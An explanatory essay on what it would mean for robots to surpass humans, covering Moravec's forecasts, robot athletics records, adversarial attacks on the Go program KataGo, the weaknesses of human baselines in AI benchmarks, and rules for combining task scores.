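# What it would mean for robots to be superior to humans in mind and body

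## The prediction and the questions it leaves open

Roboticists and futurists have predicted for decades that robots will become superior to humans in mind and body. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast that robots will "surpass humans physically and mentally by 2050", according to *Robots* (1999), a report on his new book in the February issue of The Futurist. He expected machines to reach human intelligence around 2040. The magazine added that other experts thought this would take centuries, if it happened at all.

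People usually argue about whether such a forecast will come true, but a prior question is whether anyone alive in 2050 could tell. If two careful observers could agree on every measurement of the robots and the people and still disagree about whether the robots had surpassed the people, then the forecast leaves unclear what counts as surpassing them, and waiting won't resolve that.

### What Moravec wrote

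The phrase "physically and mentally" is the magazine's. According to the publisher's description of Moravec's *Robot* (1998), the book behind the report, machines will reach human levels of intelligence by 2040 and surpass us by 2050. The description doesn't mention bodies. In the book's preface, Moravec projected "humanlike competence" in thousand-dollar computers within forty years. His own synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, predicts that robots will match human intelligence in less than fifty years, which is a weaker claim than that they will surpass it.

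Moravec came closest to the magazine's sentence in *Rise of the Robots*, a December 1999 article for Scientific American. He wrote that he was sure well-educated robots of the fourth generation he foresaw would "outperform us in any conceivable area of endeavor, intellectual or physical". He gave no year for this, and his date of "well before 2050" applied only to robot intelligence. Both claims were unchanged when the article reappeared with computer figures for 2008.

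Moravec's physical claim was once more modest. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted that the machines of 2050 and after would have "human perceptual and motor abilities and superior reasoning powers", meaning bodies equal to ours and better minds. He thought this would be enough for them to replace people in every essential task. The line in *The Futurist* therefore combines at least two different predictions, and a robot that fulfilled the 1991 prediction could fall short of the 1999 one.

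Moravec based his dates on a calculation about hardware. He started from the retina, which detects edges and motion in about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer doing the retina's work must execute a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. Scaling up by weight and rounding, Moravec arrived at 100 million MIPS for a whole human brain. He estimated that a typical personal computer of 1999 was a million times too weak, and allowed thirty or forty years to close the gap. The calculation concerns when the computing power will exist and leaves open what robots would have to do with it to count as superior.

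He was less exact about that, but he named some signs. Whole corporations would have no human employees or investors, and robot scientists would have discovered most of the scientific knowledge that existed in 2050. It would be a sign of failure if robots still lacked particular human or animal skills even after their computers had enough power to match the brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares the progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human competence, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Once the water covered the peaks, machines would converse "as intelligently as any human on any subject", and it would be self-evident that they had minds.

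The sign of failure is the best of these, because looking for it means examining particular skills. The others are less precise than they seem. Robot scientists could produce most of the world's discoveries by being numerous and cheap, even if none of them was better than a good human scientist. A firm can do without staff because wages are high, or keep staff because a law requires it. Moravec's own paper contains a counterexample to self-evidence. After his matches with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov spoke of an "alien intelligence", but the engineers who built it had watched the same games and claimed no intelligence for it at all.

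### Robots, programs and abilities

A *robot* is a computer-controlled machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. *AI software* only takes in and gives out information, so someone or something else must supply the input and act on the output. Moravec gave an example from his own university, Carnegie Mellon. Around 1990 it had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, among the hundred best players in the world, provided that someone typed in the moves. The best robot available for finding and moving the actual pieces was complex and unreliable, and this contrast is behind what is now called Moravec's paradox. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) makes the same point about medicine, where a diagnosis program can outperform people but a practitioner must still enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. A robot would have to do these tasks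 itself, so a forecast about robots is more demanding than one about AI software.

A *task* is a particular piece of work with some way to tell how well it was done, such as carrying this trunk to the third floor within five minutes. An *ability* is whatever in a person or machine accounts for performance across many tasks, as strength does for carrying trunks, lifting sacks and forcing stuck doors. Observers infer abilities from the task performance they see. A *benchmark* is a stated test or condition against which people judge progress, such as the condition in a dated forecast. A *capability profile* is a list of all of someone's scores, one for each ability or task.

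*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means an AI system at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which taken literally includes physical work such as bricklaying. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes this wording as one of several targets that have moved. *Superintelligence* is an AI system far above human level across nearly all cognitive domains, though the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the line in different places. Neither term in its usual sense covers the body, so a superintelligence could exist while the physical half of the 1999 forecast remained false.

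### Four tests of coherence

To call a forecast coherent can mean several things, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

1. It is *definite*: the words pick out a condition, so that someone who knew all the facts could say whether it held.
2. It is *consistent*: the condition does not contradict itself.
3. It is *checkable*: someone could actually find out whether the condition holds.
4. It is *robust*: the verdict does not turn on choices that could as reasonably have gone the other way.

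A phrase can pass some of these tests and fail others. "Robots will be more than human" is not definite, so there is nothing to check until someone says more. A robot that is heavier than every sumo wrestler and lighter than every jockey at the same moment is a definite idea but an inconsistent one. A robot that could outrun every person who ever lived is definite and consistent, but we can't check it because nobody timed most of those people. "The best all-round athlete in the school" may be checkable once the teachers have picked the events and the points for each, but a different and equally sensible choice of events could give the prize to another child.

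Moravec supplied a benchmark that does well on all four. He wrote that commercial mobile robots had to work reliably for at least six months before running into trouble. Customers returned machines that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves into corners, rolled over employees' feet or fell down the stairs, but they forgave a breakdown after six good months. Anyone with a calendar and a maintenance log can apply that rule. Although six months is a round number, Moravec based it on what buyers would tolerate and did not pick it to suit his robots.

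### The forklift and the porter

"Superior to humans" is harder to interpret, as comparing a forklift truck with a hotel porter shows. The truck can lift a loaded pallet that no porter could shift. It cannot take a suitcase up a narrow staircase or notice that a guest has left her passport on the desk. Nobody doubts these facts, but they do not settle whether the truck is superior to the porter, because that question leaves five things open.

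One open question is which tasks count. The truck is better than the porter at moving pallets but worse at a day's work in the hotel. Moravec's own list grew from every essential task in 1991 to any conceivable area of endeavor in 1999. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, a review of the book for a mathematicians' newsletter, reported that Moravec expected robots to overtake people in poetry, music, history, business acumen and even curiosity, though it is not obvious what task would show whether a robot or a person is more curious.

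The comparison also depends on which humans are chosen. The truck could be compared with this porter, the strongest porter in the city, or six porters with a trolley. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, wrote of robots with "the general competence of human beings", which suggests somebody ordinary, but his 1998 phrase, "any human on any subject", includes the greatest expert on each subject. It also matters whether the humans have tools, such as the trolley. *Warning intelligence not included* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) raised this problem for minds. Technology strengthens some people's abilities and lets others' waste away, and people also work in hybrid groups with machines, so "human-level" no longer refers to a single level of ability.

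The prediction also needs to specify what counts as a robot. An ordinary forklift is a tool because it needs a person to drive it. Moravec hoped to change this with a basketball-sized "navigation head", fitted with cameras and a computer, that would turn existing industrial vehicles into robots. He thought that perhaps a million forklifts might be candidates. Even then, "robots" could mean one machine that does everything or a fleet in which each machine does one thing. If one robot stacks pallets better than any porter and another climbs stairs better, robots as a group beat porters at both jobs, but no single robot does. In his 1993 article, Moravec expected the boundaries between machines to blur further, with reasoning programs borrowing robot bodies for physical work and robot minds moving into large computers to think.

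Somebody also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose the truck scores 10 for loads and 0 for stairs, and the porter scores 2 and 8 (the figures are invented). If loads count for a share *w* of the total and stairs for 1 − *w*, the truck's total is 10*w* and the porter's is 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 6*w*. The truck's total is higher whenever *w* is more than one half. Two managers who agree on every score can therefore disagree about which is better overall if one sets the share for loads at 60 per cent and the other at 40.

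Moravec's phrase "any conceivable area" seems to avoid the problem of how to weight different abilities, since a robot that is ahead in every area is ahead on any weighting. But according to Case, he also conceded that brains and computers would keep different relative strengths, and that fourth-generation robots would probably seem emotionally childlike while excelling at rapid, complex reasoning. Robots could have different relative strengths and still be ahead everywhere, by a lot in some areas and a little in others. Emotional childishness is harder to reconcile with being ahead everywhere, unless emotional maturity falls outside every area of endeavor.

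The last considerations are operating conditions and cost. The truck needs a firm floor and a charged battery, and it costs more than a porter's wages for the afternoon. Moravec took both considerations seriously. Some robots of the 1990s ran without fault for years, but only on prearranged routes, where a shifted bar code or a blocked corridor could confuse them. Moravec judged in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were already close to the brain's computing power, but that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one imitation human. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1988 he had expected humanlike performance from a ten-thousand-dollar computer in forty years, and in 1998 he expected it from a thousand-dollar computer in forty years. The later forecast moved the date back by a decade, but it also predicted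 something harder, because the computer had to cost a tenth as much.

### Winfield's objection

In February 2014, after an interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, newspapers reported that robots would outsmart their makers by 2029. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, replied in *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), which begins by asking, "What exactly does as-smart-as-humans mean?" He argued that there are several kinds of intelligence, rather than one thing that people and animals have more or less of. People have an analytical kind, which IQ tests reward, an emotional kind, which matters for making decisions, and a social kind, which they use to guess what others believe and feel.

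He added two complications in the version published by Robohub the following month, *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). First, he argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, so an engineer cannot build the mind and attach limbs afterwards. If that is right, "physically and mentally" cannot be treated as two separate tests. He also asked which human the forecasters had in mind. Presumably they meant an adult, and probably a well-educated one, rather than a newborn or a two-year-old. Such an adult is the product of years of development and upbringing, which roboticists had barely begun to understand.

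Winfield's question does not show that the phrase "as smart as humans" is meaningless. He himself confidently predicted that robots would not be as smart as humans within fifteen years, and nobody can deny a claim that has no content. He is better read as complaining that the phrase has too many meanings and betting that robots would not meet any of the demanding ones by 2029. By the tests above, the phrase is not yet definite, but a forecaster can make it so by saying which abilities and which people it refers to.

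The writer Kevin Kelly went further, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* answered that superintelligence could still exist even if this and Kelly's other objections were all correct, and it is right on this point. Size has three dimensions, yet a packing crate is bigger than a matchbox because it is longer, wider and taller. Kelly's argument has force for pairs like a crate and a plank, where one is longer and the other thicker, so calling either one "bigger" requires a rule for weighing the dimensions. Knowing that intelligence has several dimensions doesn't tell us which of these cases robots and people resemble. To find out, we need to compare their abilities, beginning with what it takes to beat people at a single task.

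## What it takes to beat humans at one task

A claim that a machine beats people at a task has five parts. Machine *M* scores above humans *H* on task *T*, by measure *S*, under conditions *C*. Two numbers then fix how strong the claim is: the margin *d* by which the machine must lead, and the reliability *R*, the share of attempts on which it must do so. If a higher score is better, and the bar means "given", the claim is

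P( *S*(M) > *S*(H) + *d* | *T*, *C* ) ≥ *R*

In a race, where lower is better, the machine's time has to be below the human time by more than *d*. A machine that satisfies a claim of this kind has *task-specific superhuman performance*. The claim needs more detail than a headline like "robot outruns human" because changing any one of the terms can make a true claim false.

### The Beijing half-marathon

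On 19 April 2026, about 100 teams entered humanoid robots in a half-marathon (21.1 kilometres) in Beijing, on a course beside the one for human runners. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon on 8 March, according to *Ratified* (2026), a notice from World Athletics, the sport's governing body. The winning robot, a model called Lightning from the phone maker Honor, finished in 50:26 with nobody steering it. Another Lightning finished in 48:19, but a person controlled it remotely.

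The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026) describes the rule that made the faster robot lose the race. The organisers multiplied every remote-controlled time by 1.2 to encourage teams to build robots that navigate for themselves. This raised the faster robot's time from 48:19 to about 57:59. Its actual time beat the human record by nine minutes, but its adjusted time missed the record by 39 seconds.

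The conditions matter as much. The remote-controlled robot crashed into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and people helped it back up. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026), its operator followed it in a golf cart. The organisers also let teams change batteries at stations along the route, and human runners have no equivalent. The conditions for human records are much stricter. Kiplimo ran 56:42 in Barcelona in 2025, but World Athletics refused to ratify the time because he ran the whole race 10 to 20 metres behind the vehicle carrying the clock. EssentiallySports' *World Athletics Announce 25-Year-Old Runner's World Record Fate Before London Marathon* (2026) cites the rule, which forbids aid from technical devices and from anybody outside the race, so it would certainly forbid a person steering the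 runner.

The human record also changed. Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia ran 56:51 on 23 August, according to World Athletics' *Kejelcha regains world half marathon record with 56:51 in Buenos Aires* (2026), and Serrano's *World Athletics ratifica cuatro récords* (2026) reports that the governing body has since ratified the time. A robot that ran 57:00 would have beaten the human record in April but not in September. The winning robot's 50:26 beats both the old and new records, but the fastest robot of 2025 took 2:40:42, a time that many amateur runners beat.

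That earlier race also illustrates the problem of reliability. Of the 21 robots that started, six finished, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. Even if all six had broken the human record, a starter picked at random would probably have lost. The robots of 2026 were much better, but some still tripped over kerbs, overheated until they smoked or followed a passing buggy off the course. The fastest robot can therefore beat the fastest human years before a robot will usually beat a human.

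### Sprints, jumps and a dropped comparison

Robots broke several more human records in August 2026 at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in a Beijing speed-skating hall. The robots' results below are from the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026), and the last column gives the official men's record, where one exists.

| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
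| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | none |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | none |

The races come closest to a fair comparison, because the robots covered the same distances as humans on two legs. People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) explains that the rules required full autonomy in every track and field event except two obstacle races. The claim also rests on more than one run, since China Daily's *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that the top three robots in the 1,500 metres all finished in about two and a half minutes or less. Global Times still warned that robot and human events are not directly comparable, because their rules and conditions differ.

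The high jump is a worse comparison. The robot Tiangong Ultra cleared 2.8843 metres in a demonstration, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026), and its team won the competition with 3.40 metres, so reports differ on the robots' best. Newspapers compared these figures with Javier Sotomayor's record of 2.45 metres, but Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* pointed out that Sotomayor took a run-up and the robots jumped from a standstill. The best standing high jump usually credited to a person is 1.90 metres, by the Swede Rune Almén in 1980. Comparing the winning jump with that mark instead of Sotomayor's increases the robot's lead from 95 centimetres to 1.5 metres.

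Even that comparison isn't exact, because officials measured the two jumps differently. *China's humanoid robots break records at WHRG* (Global Times, 2026) cites a referee who said that an instrument measures the height of a tag fixed to the lowest point of the robot's body. A human high jumper has to clear a bar, but can do so one part of the body at a time, with the head already coming down as the feet go over. A margin of a metre and a half is probably large enough for the comparison to hold despite this difference, but a margin of five centimetres would not be.

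The answer also depends on which robot is tested. The smallest humanoid at the Games, an 80-centimetre model nicknamed "Little Milk Bottle", managed a standing high jump of about 19 centimetres. The claim that robots jump higher than people is therefore true of Tiangong Ultra but false of Little Milk Bottle. Tiangong Ultra's makers designed it specifically for track and field. Lightning, the half-marathon winner, had simple blade-like appendages instead of hands, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). Whether several such specialists may count together as one machine is a question for later.

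A small change to the task reversed the robots' advantage. In the relay, four robots each had to run 100 metres and pass on a baton. Four runs at the winning sprint speed would take less than 35 seconds, which is faster than the human relay record of 36.84 seconds. The winning robots took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, nearly seven times as long as the record, and no other team finished. Passing the baton was difficult because the track was only 2.1 metres wide, and large robots following their planned movements could easily collide at the handover. Children learn to pass a baton in an afternoon, but the robots could barely do it, and a spectator would not have expected this from the 100-metre result.

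The result also depends on where the task ends. Before Tiangong Ultra ran 8.64 seconds, it ran 8.86. Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* describes how it then hit a wall and fell, giving off sparks. The crash did not affect the time, because a sprint ends at the line. If the task had been to carry a message 100 metres and hand it over, the robot would have failed. The robots' times are interesting because the task includes running on legs. If it were only to cover 100 metres quickly, machines would have won a century ago. Zhao Mingguo, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, made this point after the half-marathon by reminding reporters that cars are faster than people too.

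### A ladder of relative ability

Words like "superhuman" also cover several degrees of advantage. Writers on AI sometimes use a scale of terms for how a machine compares with people in one domain, with examples mostly from chess.

| Rung | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The machine can do nothing that the people cannot | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with an occasional surprising move | Chess in 1986, against a master |
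| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far beyond people, or winning in ways that experts fail to understand | Go from about 2017 |
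| Optimal | No possible player could do better | Checkers in 2007 |

The human opponent changes between the dates, so the steady progress they seem to show is not measured against one standard. The 1991 entry compares a home computer with a strong amateur, while the 1966 and 1986 entries use a master. The 1991 computer would have ranked somewhat lower if measured against a world champion.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the gap before 2006 may also surprise some readers. Deep Blue won two games of that match, lost one and drew three, which was enough to win the match but well short of always winning. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz played the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and won two games and drew four. Even for 2006, "never loses" is therefore more accurate than "always wins". The nine years between the two matches are almost entirely due to requiring a higher *R*.

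These levels of performance also don't always come in this order. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn perfect play in a few minutes, so a perfect program is optimal without being superhuman. In a more complex game, a machine can be strongly superhuman and still make mistakes that a human expert can see. Researchers went looking for such mistakes in Go and found them.

### Beating the best player and losing to a trick

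KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, an *adversary*, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary exploited a quirk in the rules. It secured one corner, scattered weak stones over the rest of the board and passed. KataGo was far ahead by any ordinary judgement, so it passed too, which ended the game. KataGo would have won under the conventions that human players follow, but it lost because the rules for computer play do not remove doomed stones before the count.

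The conditions could explain that result, so the researchers closed the loophole and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman. People can learn this strategy too. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

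KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, so describing its performance takes two numbers. Its average performance is its mean chance of winning over the opponents it is likely to meet, and its worst-case performance is its lowest chance of winning against any opponent it could meet. Suppose that one opponent in a hundred knows Pelrine's trick and that KataGo beats all the others. Its average is then about 99 per cent, while its worst case is 7 per cent. The average should matter to somebody choosing a training partner, and the worst case to somebody who has bet heavily on KataGo's next game against an opponent who knows about the bet.

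Amateurs could beat the first adversary, which beat KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. No ranking of these four from best to worst fits all the results, so if A beats B and B beats C, A may still lose to C.

Comparing KataGo's worst case with a champion's ordinary play is partly unfair, because nobody has tried this attack on a person. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo for an enormous number of games, and if researchers could do the same with a human champion, they might well find an embarrassing weakness there too. But a champion who lost to a ring of stones would be watching for rings the next day, while KataGo fell into the same trap game after game.

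Its developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but freshly trained adversaries still won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of their games against the three defended programs. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The weakness reported in 2023 was therefore more than a bug that a patch could remove, although these figures describe particular versions of the program and later ones may do better.

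### One model, two scores

Test conditions are harder to see in software than on a race course. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation gave two scores on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

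The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes the test to the model and returns its moves. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and the higher score came from one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long session. ARC Prize rightly regards the standard score as the one to use for comparing models, since they should all be tested under the same rules. But a customer who wants to know what the model can do with OpenAI's features may learn more from the higher score.

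Neither score shows whether the model is better than people at this task. The human mark is 100 per cent because people can solve every environment, so a machine can at best match it. The mark also doesn't show how many environments one person would solve in one sitting. If each is easy for some people and baffling for others, a typical person would score well below 100, and a machine scoring 99.9 would beat nearly everyone while remaining below the human mark.

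### Where the human score comes from

A *human baseline* is the measured human score on a test, together with the people, pay, time and tools that produced it. To make one, researchers choose the kind of people they want, recruit some, explain the task, give them a sample of the questions and mark the answers. Each step can change the human score, sometimes by more than the difference between the machine and the humans.

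Whether a machine beats humans at a task usually depends most on which humans it is compared with. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to virology. Workers from an online marketplace, with no special training, scored 34.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The paper estimated expert performance at about 89.8 per cent, using strong candidates' results in real examinations where available and educated guesses elsewhere. The best version of the language model GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, above the untrained workers but far below the estimate for experts.

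Pay and time matter because hurried people make avoidable mistakes. A well-known reading test, SQuAD, used questions about passages from Wikipedia, and its human baseline came from workers paid $9 an hour, at a suggested rate of five questions in two minutes. Rajpurkar and colleagues (2016), who made the test, counted one worker's answer as the "human" answer and the other workers' answers as correct, so a person could lose the point by marking "movement of the monsoon trough" where others had marked "monsoon trough". In January 2018 a program from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 per cent on exact matches, against 82.30 for the humans, a margin of about 13 questions in a test of roughly 9,500. The program had agreed with hurried workers about where an answer begins and ends slightly more often than another hurried worker did, but newspapers announced that machines could now read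 better than people.

People can still do poorly with more time and better tools, though. Rein and colleagues (2023), in *GPQA*, wrote graduate-level science questions and gave them to skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. They scored 34 per cent. Experts in the right field scored 65 per cent, or 74 per cent excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards. Even in a study done with great care, that nine-point difference leaves room to choose a flattering or an unflattering human baseline.

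Some human baselines rest on very few people. For years the standard human error rate on ImageNet, a contest in recognising photographs, was 5.1 per cent, which came from one person who labelled 1,500 images after a lot of practice. A second person labelled 258 images and got 12 per cent wrong. In 2015 a Microsoft program reached 4.94 per cent, and its makers described it as the first to surpass human-level performance. The program did much better than the second person, but its lead over the first was smaller than the sampling error in that person's score. With 1,500 images, that error is about 1.1 percentage points in either direction, so the same person might have scored anywhere from 4.0 to 6.2 per cent on another batch.

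The human score also depends on how people's answers are combined. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Some baselines use majority votes and others average individual scores, but both appear in tables as "human".

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the test's questions contain errors. Some of these are ambiguous wordings, but if all of them were wrong answers in the key, a candidate who answered every question correctly would score only 93.5 per cent. Anyone who scored higher would have to be reproducing some of the key's mistakes. Near the top of such a test, a machine can therefore raise its score by matching those mistakes, without learning any more about law or virology.

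Two reviews found that faults like these are common. Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined popular tests of language understanding and found that humans and programs had often answered different sets of questions, that the human participants' pay varied or was unknown, and that the answer keys contained errors. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, checked 115 baselines against a list of good practices and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims about who was ahead. These faults don't show that the machines were behind, since a careless baseline can be too high as well as too low, and a machine that scores far above every plausible human score is ahead even if the participants were badly recruited.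 The faults matter most when the scores are close, which is also when people are most likely to announce that a machine has overtaken humans.

### Scores beyond human reach

Once a machine beats the best person, the human score is no longer a useful benchmark. This isn't a problem in the 100 metres, because a stopwatch can time a run of 8.64 seconds as well as one of 9.58, and will still work if robots reach five. Many mental tasks are also far easier to check than to do. Nobody can factor a 100-digit number by hand in a reasonable time, but once a machine has found the factors, a computer can check them by multiplying them together.

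Chess uses the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half, so a lead of 400 points predicts about 0.91. Because programs can play each other, their ratings can keep rising long after they pass the best human's. Comparing their ratings with human ratings is less reliable, since the programs now play almost entirely among themselves. A single rating per player can also hide a lot about who beats whom, as in Go, where amateurs can beat an adversarial program that beats KataGo, which in turn beats amateurs.

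Handicaps give a more direct measure. In Go, a weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts, and the number needed to make the contest even measures the gap between the players. Top professionals used to think that a perfect player could give them only one or two stones and still have an even game. After playing the program AlphaGo, they raised that estimate to three or four.

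For a few games, we know the best that any player can do. In 2007 a team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so we can count how often a person or program turns a drawn position into a lost one. Even a much faster program cannot do better on this measure than one that never makes that mistake.

Performance on other tasks can't be timed, easily checked or tested against an opponent. If a machine writes a plan to protect a city from floods over the next fifty years, and the plan is too complicated for any engineer to judge, engineers' grades will mostly measure how convincing it is. If the city adopted the plan, people would know in fifty years whether the streets had stayed dry, but not what would have happened under the engineers' plan.

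## Better at everything, better on balance, or better at most things

Even if everyone accepted the scores for every task, someone would still have to choose a rule for deciding from those scores whether robots were superior to people overall. Three rules are in common use, and they can give different answers from the same scores. The table has invented scores out of ten for the human caretaker of a block of flats and for three robots that might replace him.

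| Task | Caretaker | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying furniture | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Clearing snow | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Mending locks | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Finding leaks | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Calming angry tenants | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 24 | 32 | 29 |
| Tasks at which it beats the caretaker | – | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Robot C *dominates* the caretaker, which means it is at least as good as he is at every task and better at one or more. Robots A and B do not, since each is worse than him at something. A *weighted index* combines the scores into one number. Someone converts them to a common scale, chooses a weight for each task, and adds up the weighted scores. The totals here are a simple index with equal weights, on which Robot B scores higher than the caretaker and Robot A scores lower. A *coverage threshold* requires a robot to be better at a stated share of the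 tasks, such as "most". Robot A meets that threshold because it is better at four of the five tasks. Robot B has the highest total of all but fails, because it is better at only two.

### Better at everything

People who disagree about which tasks matter most can still agree that one competitor dominates another, because dominance doesn't depend on how the tasks are weighted. Robot C is never behind the caretaker, so no choice of weights can put the caretaker ahead. Conversely, a robot that wins under every possible set of positive weights must dominate, because if it were worse at even one task, it would lose when nearly all the weight was on that task.

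However, dominance leaves most pairs unranked. Suppose two competitors are equally likely to lead at each of *n* tasks, independently and without ties. The chance that one of them leads at all *n* is 2 × (1/2)^*n*, which is 1 in 16 for five tasks and 1 in 512 for ten. Real abilities tend to be correlated, which makes dominance more likely, but on a long list of tasks the stronger competitor will still usually trail on at least one.

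One exception, however small, rules out dominance. If Robot C scored 4.9 for calming tenants, it would no longer dominate the caretaker, though the difference would not matter to any landlord. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies forecasts about AI, gives the example of waiters. If a few diners prefer to be served by a human, machines cannot entirely compete for the job, but this matters little.

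Forecasters can deal with such cases by leaving them out. In surveys of AI researchers, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but respondents must ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. This is sensible, but each exclusion is still a judgement about what matters, because it gives the excluded thing no weight and everything else full weight. Somebody who wants a particular verdict can therefore keep adding exclusions to favour robots or tasks to favour humans.

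A robot can also dominate with only a slight advantage. If it equalled the caretaker at four tasks and was slightly better at the fifth, it would dominate him but would not be "better at most tasks".

### Better on balance

An index always gives a verdict, even if it is sometimes a tie. With scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to one, the index is

*I* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

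Robot B scores five marks higher than the caretaker at each of two tasks, carrying furniture and clearing snow, and one mark lower at everything else. If those two tasks have a combined weight of *w*, Robot B is ahead when 5*w* > 1 − *w*, or when *w* is more than one sixth. Robot A scores one mark higher than the caretaker at four tasks and five lower at calming angry tenants, so it is ahead only if calming tenants has a weight of less than one sixth. With equal weights, calming tenants counts for one fifth, and Robot A is narrowly behind. A landlord who knows the right weights only roughly can therefore be fairly sure about Robot B but not about Robot A.

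The common scale matters as much as the weights. Suppose the landlord decides that six marks are enough to get any sofa upstairs or clear any path, so he caps both scores at six. Robot B's total falls from 32 to 24, one point below the caretaker's, although neither the robot's work nor the weights have changed.

Money is an obvious common scale because employers already use it to compare very different kinds of work, but a machine can be worth as much as a human worker without having the abilities that made people interested in the comparison. AI Impacts points out that companies will pay more for some machines than for a person, and that in this sense a microscope might already be superhuman. Prices also hide differences in quality. If machines replaced every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts for much less money, they would score higher than people on an index that included price.

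Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of machine intelligence is also a weighted index, but its weights come from a mathematical formula rather than anyone's budget.

### Better at most things

A coverage threshold allows exceptions and only requires counting tasks, so nobody has to compare a mark for carrying sofas with a mark for mending locks. But there is no natural way to divide work into tasks. If the landlord splits "calming angry tenants" into disputes about noise, rent, parking, pets, bins and lost keys, the list grows from five tasks to ten. Robot A is hopeless at all six kinds of dispute, so its share falls from 80 per cent to 40, and it is no longer better at most tasks.

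Counting wins also ignores the size of each win or loss. Robot A's zero with tenants counts as one loss, just as a 4.9 would have, even if the zero means that half the tenants move out.

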